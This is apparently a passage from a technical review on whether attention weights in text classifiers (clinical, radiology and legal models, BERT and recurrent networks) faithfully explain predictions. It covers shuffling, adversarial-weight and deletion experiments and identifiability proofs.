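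They also chose the heads and word pairs after looking at the links, from 144 heads and many possible pairs. The table therefore contains some of the clearest patterns they found, and readers can infer little from it about a typical head. For head (6,10), they discarded cases where a word was linked to itself or a near-identical form, which may have removed some misses.

The 86.0% for head (7,12) is the share of known "no lesions" phrases in which the head made the link. It doesn't measure how often the head makes such a link when there is no negation. Putelli and colleagues note that the head also connects adjectives and other words, and they decline to call it a negation head. Someone using it to find negations in new reports would also need to know its false alarm rate.

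Most importantly, none of this connects a head to a label. Linking "left" to "right" doesn't obviously help decide whether a scan is suspicious. Linking "lesions" to "non" could help, but the researchers didn't switch the head off or check whether it behaves differently in reports that the classifier gets wrong. They also didn't look at the model before fine-tuning. If head (7,12) already linked nouns to negations then, the pattern would be part of the model's general knowledge of Italian, which the classifier might not use.

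### Laws and court rulings

Legal studies have mostly inspected recurrent classifiers, whose single attention layer is easier to display. In *Extreme Multi-Label Legal Text Classification*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2019) trained several of these classifiers on 57,000 EU laws, which the EU's publications office had labelled with concepts such as "citrus fruit" and "health control". The laws averaged more than 700 words each and about five of the collection's 4,271 labels.

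One classifier had a single set of attention weights, so its heatmap has one colour. Another had a separate set for each label, so its heatmap can show each label in a different colour. This is a sensible way around the vocabulary problem, because when the weights for "citrus fruit" and "health control" highlight different words in the same law, differences between documents can't be the reason. The second classifier was also slightly more accurate, scoring 0.766 against 0.758 on a measure of how many of the top five labels were correct.

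Label-wise attention produces about 3.1 million weights for a 725-word law, but the heatmaps in Chalkidis and colleagues' paper show only a few labels for a few examples. They call the heatmaps "indicative results", cite Jain and Wallace's criticism of attention, and leave to future work whether the heatmaps explain the predictions.

Newer encoders may leave fewer word-level attention weights to display. *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance* (2026) describes a classifier of legal outcomes built on ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. Its developers found that another layer of attention over the tokens was redundant and made the classifier more sensitive to noise. They switched to a single vector for the whole case and computed attention weights over the possible outcomes, so the weights can't be used to shade words in the text.

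Bertalan and Ruiz, in *Using attention methods to predict judicial outcomes*, drew much stronger conclusions from attention. They trained a hierarchical attention network on 1,681 homicide rulings and 786 corruption rulings from São Paulo, and it predicted acquittal or conviction with about 99% accuracy. They ranked words by attention weight, separately for each outcome. In the homicide convictions, the model gave high weights to words such as "gun shots", "blows" and "punches". In the acquittals, it gave high weights to "mother", "origin" and "childhood". They concluded from this that courts considered the defendant's social background in many acquittals.

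The lists don't support this very well. "Bo", an abbreviation for an incident report, comes first in both lists with a weight of 0.521. "Sala" (room) has 0.407 in both, and "infância" (childhood), one of the words behind the claim about social background, has 0.379 in both. These identical weights suggest that the same stock sentences occur in both kinds of ruling. Other high-ranking words are people's names, cities and "postal code", which look more like parts of a header than reasons for a ruling.

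Bertalan and Ruiz infer that conviction words have more influence because the 20th word on the conviction list has a higher weight than the 20th on the acquittal list (0.42 against 0.36 for homicide). But the conviction list draws on 466,461 tokens and the acquittal list on 248,460, and the top 20 weights from a larger pool tend to be higher anyway. The classifier's input also includes the text of the ruling itself, with terms such as "prison" and "sentence", so a high weight on "sentence" may only mean that the classifier is using the judge's announcement of the outcome.

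### Larger models since 2025

Recent studies apply the same methods to models with billions of parameters. In *Enhanced language models for predicting and understanding HIV care disengagement*, Wei, Shao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on medical records from Tanzania. The model predicted which HIV patients would miss a scheduled visit by at least 28 days. Its AUC was 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A gradient-boosting model, a standard method for tabular data, reached 0.71.

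When the language model received only summaries of the records, it gave the most attention to "sex", "age", gaps in follow-up care and missed or delayed appointments. Wei and colleagues took this to suggest that these factors are "most critical" for the predictions, but they report no test in which they removed the factors. The gradient-boosting model ranked age, number of pills, days since diagnosis and weight highest. Wei and colleagues read the difference as a sign that the language model has a more nuanced understanding of patient engagement. The rankings could also differ because they are based on different measures of importance.

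The format of the records may also have influenced the attention weights. The input uses fixed phrases, and the paper's list of them starts with age and sex. If those came first in the prompt too, every later token could attend to them, while very few tokens could attend to the last fields. When the model received both summaries and full records, the word "summary" got the most attention. This may mean the summaries were useful, as Wei and colleagues believe, or that the model uses the word to mark a position in the text. Shuffling the fields would help to separate these explanations.

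Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in their case to classify patients' fitness for surgery. They plotted the 30 pairs of phrases with the most attention and ranked phrases by the attention from the final output token, which is at least the position that produces the answer. However, they had removed standard English stop words from the earlier discharge notes using a common software package whose default list includes "no" and "not", and a heatmap cannot highlight negations that are missing from the input. A gradient-boosting model using word frequencies also performed better overall, with an F1 score of 0.815 against 0.780 for the Llama model.

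Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy Clinical Diagnosis Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied two 7-billion-parameter models that diagnose appendicitis, pancreatitis and gallbladder inflammation from patient records. A larger model marked the relevant examination findings, lab results and scan reports, and people corrected the marks. Li and colleagues then scored each attention head by how often it put its largest weight inside a marked passage as the diagnosing model wrote its answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ten highest-scoring heads were mostly the same for all three diseases. In a version of DeepSeek-R1 they varied more, especially for lab results and scans. Li and colleagues state that the score shows a statistical association and doesn't establish that a head is responsible for a correct diagnosis.

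Other work from the same period still treats attention weights as explanations for predictions. *Hierarchical embedding attention for overall survival prediction in lung cancer* (2025) describes a patient with a predicted 86% risk of death within 29 months, and attributes the score mainly to other illnesses and treatments because the sentences that mention them had high weights. Those weights were 0.081 and 0.069, so if the weights sum to one, as usual, about 85% of the attention went elsewhere. *Domain-Specific Pretraining of NorDeClin-Bidirectional Encoder Representations From Transformers* (2025) reports that attention was fairly uniform across a made-up Norwegian clinical note, and takes this as a sign that the model considers the whole context. It also takes the high weights on "diarrhea" and "Crohn disease" as a sign that these terms matter, an approach flexible enough that almost any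 heatmap could be read in the model's favor.

Attention weights seem more useful when someone can check the result. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) describes a system that uses them to cite the source of each statement in a clinical summary. The system worked better with medically fine-tuned models than with general ones. A clinician can read the cited passage and see whether it supports the statement, regardless of what role the weights played in producing that statement.

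### From association to cause

Inspection can establish that a head regularly puts its weight on certain words in certain documents. Comparing the results with a fair baseline and checking them on new documents can make this a reliable finding about the model. Inspection can also suggest what to test. If head (7,12) helps the radiology classifier recognise negative reports, switching it off should cause more errors on reports that contain "no lesions" than on others, and more than switching off a random head from the same layer.

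But the weights alone can't show why a classifier chose a label, because different decisions can come with almost the same weights. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) compares pairs of medical imaging inputs, one that a model answered correctly and one that it answered incorrectly. The attention maps were very similar, even after the researchers excluded the scans' black background, so they looked for the difference in the value vectors. The same could happen with text. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, object that attention weights in language models leave out the value vectors, and Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, note that averaging weights across heads has proved unreliable for finding influential tokens.

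Finding out whether a model uses a piece of evidence requires changing that evidence. *ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that predict harmful interactions between drugs. Where two drugs had a known link, such as an enzyme that both affect, several models received it as part of their input. Masking or disrupting the link barely changed the predictions of several of these models, but it changed those of fine-tuned language models a lot.

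## Experiments that change or remove attention

To test whether a classifier relies on a heavily weighted word, a researcher can change the word's attention weight or delete the word, and see whether the label changes. Three papers from 2019 reported such experiments. Their results are mostly compatible, although their conclusions sound contradictory, and much of the dispute was about what an explanation must do. All three papers studied classifiers that transformers were already replacing, most of which had a recurrent network below the attention layer.

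### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both expectations on seven classification tasks, with texts ranging from film reviews to hospital discharge summaries, and on several question-answering and inference tasks.

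They used two other measures of importance. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when the input for a word changes slightly, here with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out deletes the word and records how far the output moves. They compared each ranking of words with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.4 means two rankings agree on the order of about 70% of word pairs.

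For the recurrent classifiers, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the classification tasks, and leave-one-out gave similar values. The two clinical tasks were near the top of this range, at 0.38 to 0.47. In a model without a recurrent layer, where each hidden state depends on a single word, τ was higher, between 0.65 and 0.81.

Low values could be noise, since a 2,000-word discharge summary contains many irrelevant words whose ranking is meaningless. Jain and Wallace replied that this noise should also affect the comparison between gradients and leave-one-out, but the two generally agreed with each other much more than either did with attention. They conceded that attention might still pick out the same few top words as the other measures.

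They then changed the weights directly. For each text, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, left everything else alone, and took the median change in the output. In the hostile film review where "waste" had a large weight, the median change was 0.006. They also searched for adversarial weights, meaning weights as different as possible from the originals that still give nearly the same prediction:

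$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}(\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, computed here with natural logarithms, so its maximum is about 0.69 instead of 1. For many texts, the search got close to that maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention weight from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

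This is less surprising given that the classifier's output depends on a weighted average of the hidden states, so the score must stay within the range of scores that the individual states would give. Suppose the recurrent layer has spread information about the class so widely that each state alone would score between −4.2 and −3.8. Any set of weights then gives a probability between about 0.015 and 0.022.

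The diabetes task was an exception. When the classifier predicted that a patient had a diabetes code, changing the weights often changed the prediction a lot, and very different weights that preserved it were hard to find. When it predicted no code, very different weights could preserve the prediction. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that are near-certain signs of diabetes, without which the positive prediction drops sharply if the classifier doesn't attend to them. The summary of a patient without diabetes has no such words, so a heat map of it may have nothing meaningful to highlight. Many domain classifiers detect a condition that most documents lack, so this difference between positive and negative predictions could matter more in practice than the average result.

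### Erasing weights until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, held attention to a lower standard, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, whatever those states contain. They trained classifiers on Yahoo questions sorted into ten topics and on IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews sorted by rating. To erase a hidden state, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the other weights to sum to one.

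The experiments began with hierarchical networks, whose last attention layer weights sentences. Erasing the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, which is some evidence that the weights reflect importance. But in 84% to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the decision. One reason is that sentences can be redundant. If three sentences of a question are about sport, the classifier can still choose the right topic when any one of them is erased.

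To deal with redundancy, they erased states one at a time, starting with the highest weight, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should flip it after few erasures. They compared the attention order with a random order, an order based on gradients, and one based on the product of gradient and weight. Attention often did better than the random order but much worse than the gradients. In every model with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the documents where the gradient order flipped the decision sooner than attention outnumbered those where attention was sooner by at least 1.6 to 1.

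In recurrent models with a single attention layer over all the words, the decision often didn't change until most of the states had been removed, so the few words that stand out in a heat map weren't enough to account for it. The decision changed after far fewer removals in convolutional models, where each state draws on only two neighbours on either side, and after fewer still in models with no encoder. In these last models, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients or better.

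This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the recurrent encoder is the problem. Erasing the state at "nodules" doesn't remove all information about the word if neighbouring states already contain some of it. Attention weights are easier to interpret without this mixing, but removing the recurrent encoder lowered the single-layer models' accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points.

### Uniform weights, random seeds and retrained adversaries

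Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations with gradients but rejected the adversarial weights as evidence. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the text, together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights and chosen new ones separately for each document, without showing that any single model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding a second set of weights doesn't make the first one false.

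"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests, using six of the classification tasks from "Attention is not Explanation". The simplest test replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrained the model. On the two news tasks, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01, so attention contributed almost nothing there and shuffling its weights could hardly have mattered. The paper dropped those two tasks for that reason. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

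Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. The weights were fairly stable for short film-review sentences. They varied widely for discharge summaries without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights for those summaries less impressive. This variation also means that retraining a classifier can produce a quite different heat map for the same patient, even if the prediction stays the same.

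For the third test, they built a simple network that processes each word separately, with no access to its neighbours, and gave it fixed weights from elsewhere. If the recurrent model's weights mark informative words, they should help this network too. The fourth test trained a whole new model to imitate the original's predictions while moving its attention away:

$$\text{loss} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

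The subscripts a and b refer to the adversary and the base model. TVD measures the difference between their predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how much the second counts. F1 scores on the four remaining tasks were as follows:

| Model | Source of weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
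| Recurrent | Equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word | Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word | Learned | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word | Recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word | Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better on all four tasks with the recurrent model's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary. The benefit was largest on the diabetes task, again probably because a few words determine the classification.

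The adversaries' results are harder to interpret. Wiegreffe and Pinter found trained models with quite different attention and almost the same predictions, although the weights couldn't be changed as much as in Jain and Wallace's search. On full reviews, one adversary scored 0.906, and its attention had an average JSD of 0.405 from the base model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the poor results in the table's last row as a sign that adversarial weights are worse explanations.

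However, those weights came from a more extreme setting of λ. On diabetes, the adversary's own F1 score had already dropped to 0.690 at that setting, so part of the poor result reflects a worse model. That doesn't explain the result on full reviews, where the adversary still scored 0.905 but the simple network dropped to 0.700 when using its weights. But an adversary may have learned to store the review's sentiment in the hidden state at "was" and then attend to "was". Its weights would correctly show where it gets its information but would be useless to a network that receives only the word "was".

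The third test therefore shows whether the highlighted words are informative in general, not whether this classifier used them. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed with the other side on a narrower point, concluding that their adversaries should "provide pause" to anyone who wants one true, faithful account from attention.

### Five predictions from patient records

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the original tests on medical text, where a misleading explanation could do more harm. They used intensive-care records to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 conditions a patient had. They also used the records of 7,174 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital to predict readmission for complications after knee surgery and after hip surgery. The notes averaged between about 2,600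 and 3,900 tokens per patient.

The team compared a recurrent network with and without attention, and added logistic regression on word counts as a baseline. They also tried a new kind of substitute weight. Logistic regression gives each word a coefficient, the log odds, which measures how strongly the word points towards or away from an outcome. They took the absolute values of these coefficients, ignoring context, and turned them into attention weights with a softmax. In one version they swapped these weights into a trained network at test time, and in another they used them throughout training. The table gives the AUC for each version:

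| Task | Logistic regression | Recurrent, no attention | Recurrent, learned attention | Log odds at test time | Log odds in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee complications | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hip complications | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 25 conditions | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

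Attention raised the recurrent network's AUC by 0.08 to 0.13, but its weights were poor explanations of the predictions. Their average τ with gradients was between 0.24 and 0.49, compared with 0.55 to 0.89 in a model that didn't mix information between words. Shuffling the weights or replacing them with adversarial ones left the predictions unchanged in a large majority of cases.

The log-odds weights also often differed a lot from the learned ones, but replacing the learned weights with them changed the predictions fairly little. In one example the output moved from 0.798 to 0.800. For the 25 conditions, however, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.81, and a measure more sensitive to rare outcomes fell from 0.58 to 0.48. The surgical results are also noisy, because only 48 knee patients and 75 hip patients in the test sets had complications.

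Jain and colleagues concluded that nobody should treat these weights as explanations of a prediction. Their log-odds experiment also fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's view, because it replaced one set of weights that favours informative words with another such set. The network seems to require weights of this kind, but many different sets work. A clinician looking at the learned weights would probably see relevant words, but couldn't conclude that the prediction would have been different without them.

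Logistic regression came within 0.01 of the attention network's AUC on all five tasks. Its score is a sum of contributions from individual words, so those contributions explain each prediction exactly. On these tasks, a hospital could have used logistic regression to get explanations with almost no loss in AUC.

### From weights to words in transformers

Only part of the dispute has concerned transformers, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes it as based largely on encoders used for classification. In BERT, changing one attention matrix changes the input to every later layer.

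*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) builds on Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that a model learns its attention weights jointly with its other parameters. Changing the attention weights without retraining creates a model that no training would have produced, and its behaviour may reveal little about the original.

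The objection has less force for the 2019 classifiers, where shuffled weights still give an average of the same hidden states and only the output layer processes the result. In a transformer, changed weights in layer 3 can send unfamiliar vectors through nine more layers, so a large change in the label could come from the disruption. An unchanged label is better evidence that the classifier didn't need those particular weights for that document. The objection also doesn't apply to Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries, which were fully trained models.

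*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how doubts about interpreting models by reading attention weights led researchers to intervene on whole heads. Other researchers left the model unchanged and deleted words from the text. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) did this in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, using five kinds of encoder, including BERT with an extra attention layer on top, and five datasets, including discharge summaries of patients with anemia. Deleting the word with the highest weight changed 8.4% of decisions with one form of attention and 5.4% with another. Choosing the word by the product of weight and gradient raised these figures to 11.7% and 8.2%.

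They also tried to repair attention by multiplying each word's contribution by a learned score that ignores context. This helped only in combination with gradients, where one version raised the figure from 11.7% to 14.0%. For the plain weights, the figure fell from 8.4% to 7.3%.

Eggen and colleagues found a similar order with BERT classifiers. They ranked words by several methods, masked the top-ranked ones, and averaged the drop in the predicted label's probability over several amounts of masking. On film reviews, the average drop was 0.039 for random ranking, 0.133 for attention from [CLS] averaged over all layers and heads, 0.178 for SHAP (the method that Courtman and colleagues used), and 0.236 for attention multiplied by its positive gradients. On news articles, SHAP gave a larger drop than the gradient method, but plain attention was again well above random ranking and well below both.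 These results are close to what Serrano and Smith found in much smaller models.

### Choosing the most faithful of 784 readings

Averaging all layers and heads may not be the best way to read BERT's attention. In *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022) considered many alternatives. They averaged the heads' matrices, multiplied them, or picked a single head, and did the same for the layers. They then took one value per word from the resulting matrix, using the [CLS] row, the [CLS] column, the column averages or the column maxima. With 12 heads and 12 layers, this gives (2 + 12) × (2 + 12) × 4 = 784 ways to score the words in a document.

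Their method, Optimus Prime, scores all 784 for each document and keeps the best. To get the score, it replaces each token in turn with [UNK], BERT's token for unknown words, and records how far the predicted probability p falls. For ordinary attention weights, which are always positive, the score is

$$\mathrm{RFT} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\frac{p(x) - p(x^{(-i)})}{r_i}$$

where S is the number of tokens, $x^{(-i)}$ is the text with token i replaced, and $r_i$ is the token's rank in the reading. A reading scores well if the tokens it ranks highest are the ones whose replacement lowers the probability most. A cheaper version, Optimus Batch, chooses one reading for a whole set of documents and then keeps using it. Optimus Label chooses a separate reading for each predicted label.

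Two of the seven datasets were biomedical. One contained reports of brain MRI scans, which the classifier sorted by whether they described an acute stroke. On these reports, the usual reading of attention (averaging over heads and layers, then taking the [CLS] row) scored 0.063, the best fixed reading scored 0.081, and choosing a reading for each document scored 0.110. The other contained abstracts about ten hallmarks of cancer, on which the usual reading scored 0.239, the best fixed reading 0.240, choosing for each document 0.349, and choosing for each label 0.417.

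These comparisons are circular as evidence that the chosen readings are more faithful. Optimus Prime keeps the reading with the highest of 784 scores for each document, so its average score can't be lower than that of any fixed reading from the same set. The best of 784 random rankings would also beat a typical one. Mylonas and colleagues report one check that doesn't reuse the score, agreement with human rationales. On that check, the fixed reading had a better average rank than the readings chosen for each document.

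Choosing by a score is still reasonable if the score measures what the user wants. For finding which single words matter most when replaced, Optimus Prime is better than the usual heat map. But it has to replace every token and measure the effect before it can choose, and those measurements already show which words matter most. Ranking the tokens by the measured drops gives the highest possible score without using attention weights.

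The fixed reading makes more sense than choosing a reading for each document, because it takes almost no time to apply once someone has chosen it. A film review took about 0.009 seconds with the fixed reading and 132 seconds when the reading was chosen for that review. A fair test would involve choosing the reading on one set of documents, then judging it on others by a different measure. The gain may be small, as with the cancer abstracts, where the score rose by only 0.001.

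### Removing the most attended sentences from legal cases

Pawar and colleagues tested their attention-based statute predictor by deleting the sentences that made up its explanation and checking whether it still predicted the statute. The model has three attention heads for each statute, and the explanation consists of the top sentence from each head, so it is one to three sentences long. They also ran the opposite test, giving the model only these sentences.

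On Indian court cases, with 100 possible statutes, deleting the selected sentences removed 25,429 of 59,087 predictions (43%), and the selected sentences alone reproduced 71% of predictions. On European Court of Human Rights cases, with ten possible articles, deletion removed 12% of predictions, and the selected sentences alone reproduced 90%.

The paper suggests that the European cases are longer and more repetitive, which would explain the 12%. If ten sentences describe overcrowded cells, the model can still predict the article on inhuman treatment after three of them are removed. The low figure therefore doesn't show that the three sentences were irrelevant, but a lawyer shouldn't read them as the facts on which the prediction depends.

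The 43% is more encouraging, since the Indian test cases average 57 sentences and the deletion removes at most three. But the paper gives no figures for deleting the same number of random sentences, or for keeping only random ones. This comparison matters especially for the 90%, because there are ten articles to choose from, some of them common, and many sentences about detention might be enough by themselves. Both tests include the model's wrong predictions, as a test of faithfulness should, so a sentence can be necessary for a mistake.

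### What the missing words do to the test

A weakness of all deletion tests is that the classifier must process text unlike its training data. Suppose a radiology report contains "no nodules seen". Deleting "nodules" leaves "no seen", which no radiologist would write, and the output may change because the text is strange. Deleting "no" leaves "nodules seen", a normal phrase with the opposite meaning. The two deletions could change the output by the same amount for different reasons.

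Deleting a word also shifts the position of every later word and makes the words on either side adjacent. In an example from Mylonas and colleagues, one word's attention to another rises from 0.07 to 0.12 when they delete the "is" between the two, but only to 0.08 when they replace it with [UNK]. They prefer [UNK] to [MASK], the token that hides words in BERT's pretraining, because BERT has learned to guess the hidden word and might partly restore it. But [UNK] is probably rare in the text BERT learned from, since word pieces can spell almost anything. Eggen and colleagues used a mask token, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Mylonas and colleagues.

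Erasing attention weights inside the model causes the same problem. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights because the document's vector would otherwise shrink towards zero, which never happened in training. Rescaling corrects the vector's size, but when most of the states are gone, the average of the few that remain may still be unusual.

The problem grows with the amount of text removed. A 57-sentence court case still looks like a court case after losing three sentences, but not after being cut to one. Pawar and colleagues' model encodes each sentence separately, so the remaining sentences at least keep their original vectors. In BERT, any deletion can change the vectors of all the remaining words.

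Deleting the same number of random words gives a baseline for the damage any deletion causes, and takes little compute. It is an imperfect control, because random deletions mostly remove common words, and losing "the" harms a sentence less than losing its main noun. A better control would delete random words of the same frequency and part of speech. Training the classifier on texts with missing words would make its training data more like the shortened texts, but would produce a new classifier, which might rely on different words from the original.

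## What the mathematics lets an attention weight say

Jain and Wallace found by experiment that very different attention weights can lead to the same prediction. This is partly because a head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, and many sets of weights can produce the same average.

### Different weights, same output

Suppose a head reads three tokens whose values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give 0.5 + 1.5, which is also 2. A heat map of the first row would highlight the middle word, and a heat map of the second would leave it blank. (A softmax never produces an exact zero, but 0.499, 0.002 and 0.499 also give 2.)

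The two rows differ by (0.3, −0.6, 0.3). Adding any multiple of this difference to either row leaves the output and the row's total unchanged, so infinitely many rows give an output of 2. The only limit on the multiple is that no weight may fall below zero.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved the general case. Let $\delta_j$ be the change to the weight on token j, and $v_j$ that token's value vector. The head's output and the row's total stay the same if

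$$\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_j \delta_j = 0.$$

In BERT-base, a value vector has 64 entries, so keeping a head's output fixed imposes 64 equations on the changes to a row of attention weights. Keeping the sum of the weights at 1 adds one more. A 500-token report has 500 unknown changes, which leaves at least 500 − 65 = 435 independent ways to change the row. Softmax weights are all positive, and they stay positive if the change is small enough. By the same count, the output can determine the weights uniquely only if the text has at most 65 tokens, and most discharge summaries and court rulings are longer than that.

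The number 435 is the number of directions in which a row of weights can change, but it doesn't measure how far the row can move. A weight of 0.001 can fall by at most 0.001, so a sharply peaked row may have only alternatives that look much like it. The model also computes exactly one row for each token in a text, and the proof doesn't imply otherwise. But the rest of the network receives only the head's output, which would be the same for any of the alternatives.

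Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which subtracts from each row of attention weights the part that has no effect on the head's output. They computed it for the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. Raw and effective weights were identical up to 64 tokens and became less similar in longer passages. The large peak of attention to [SEP] in BERT's middle layers was absent from the effective weights, which fits the idea that attention to [SEP] works as a no-op. However, effective weights can be negative, so they can't be read as proportions.

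### Naim and Asher's efficient attention

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, reply that the formal arguments against attention as explanation are incorrect. In their view, a faithful explanation must support claims such as "if the weights had been different, the prediction would have been different". Such a claim fails when many rows of attention weights give the same output, so they replace these rows with one representative, which they call efficient attention.

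The projection removes from a row everything that changes neither the output nor the row's total. In the three-token example, it removes the component along (1, −2, 1), so both of the earlier rows become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This restores uniqueness, because rows that give the same output from the same values always have the same projection.

However, the projection discards differences between weights that a reader wanted to see. It is the row with the smallest sum of squares among all rows with a given output and total, so it tends towards even weights. Here it gives the three words equal weight, although the model put 0.6 on one of them. Naim and Asher themselves observe that efficient weights in their classification tasks are close to uniform.

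Efficient weights can be negative. With the values 1, 2 and 3 again, the row (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) projects to about (0.758, 0.333, −0.092). The paper also claims to prove that efficient weights are never negative, which would make them an improvement on effective attention, but its proof by induction, which works for two tokens, fails at three.

Naim and Asher experimented with Wiegreffe and Pinter's type of classifier, which has one attention layer between an encoder and a decoder, on two sets of film reviews and two of news. They first checked that efficient weights give the same predictions as the original weights. The predictions typically differed by 0.02 to 0.03, which they attribute to calculation error. The algebra guarantees equal predictions, so this check tests only the computation.

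Next they compared the efficient weights of the original models with those of Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries, and called the differences negligible. But on a relative scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the average distance was 0.15 for one news dataset, 0.29 and 0.33 for the film reviews, and 0.70 for the other news dataset. There is no mathematical reason to expect a match, because each adversary is a separately trained model with its own hidden states, and the uniqueness result covers only rows applied to the same values.

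Finally, they replaced every weight a with 1 − a and found that both the efficient weights and the predictions changed. For a 200-word review, the new weights would sum to 199 instead of 1, and the paper mentions no rescaling. The predictions may have changed simply because the decoder received a much larger vector than any it received in training.

So the reply mostly fails, since it proves Brunner and colleagues' theorem itself instead of refuting it. Efficient attention gives each head output a unique row, but different head outputs can still lead to the same label, and people usually consult a heat map to explain the label.

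### Whether queries and keys could produce the alternatives

A better objection to the theorem is that it treats the weights as free numbers, although a model has to compute them from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that computing them this way limits the possible matrices. With 64-entry keys, the matrix of attention scores has rank at most 64, so all its rows are linear combinations of at most 64 of them.

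Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on film reviews and took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they built 1,000 random alternative attention matrices that left the head's output unchanged, then calculated the scores each would need. Every alternative needed a score matrix with a rank above 64, so the head couldn't have produced any of them. This doesn't show that the original weights are unique, because they changed each row at random, and random changes rarely give low-rank scores. A deliberate search might find alternatives with a low enough rank, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still describe attention weights as prone to be non-unique.

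The rank limit also doesn't determine whether the model could produce an alternative row in the last layer of a BERT classifier. Only the [CLS] row counts there, and a single row always has rank 1. The answer depends on which parts of the model may change.

If only the query may change, the model usually can't produce different weights with the same output. There are exceptions. If the three tokens have the keys 0, 1 and 0, a query of about 1.1 produces the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), a query of 0 produces equal weights, and a very negative query produces weights close to (0.5, 0, 0.5). The output is 2 in every case, but only because of a coincidence in the numbers. If the third value is 3.3 instead of 3, each query gives a different output. In BERT, the query and the output each have 64 entries, so there are as many equations as unknowns, and a small change to the query will normally change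 the output.

If the learned query and key matrices can change too, the model can produce almost any row of attention weights. BERT's token vectors have 768 entries, so the vectors for 500 tokens can be linearly independent. When they are, some choice of matrices gives [CLS] any desired set of scores. A differently trained head could therefore put its weight on other words in this report and still output the same vector. But the same matrices would also set the weights in every other report, where the outputs would usually differ.

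Recent theorems confirm that a large enough set of inputs removes the ambiguity. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) gives a procedure for a single head whose value matrix is invertible. It first feeds in one-token texts, where the weight must be 1, to learn the values. It then feeds in one text with one more token than the value vectors have entries, solves for the weights, and recovers the scores from the ratios of the weights. By Brunner and colleagues' count, this is the longest text that leaves no freedom in the weights.

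Konda (2026) proved in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* that in a stack of attention layers, the full input-output function determines every layer's score matrix for almost all parameter settings. The theorem assumes one head per layer and no feed-forward steps or residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output), so it doesn't cover BERT. Recovering the score matrices also becomes impractical as layers are added. Detecting the last layer's scores from derivatives at the zero input requires derivatives of order 3 for one layer, 7 for two, 19 for three and 55 for four.

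These results concern a model's behaviour on all possible inputs, so they are compatible with Brunner and colleagues' theorem. Someone reading a heat map has only one document, and many heat maps are consistent with the model's output for it.

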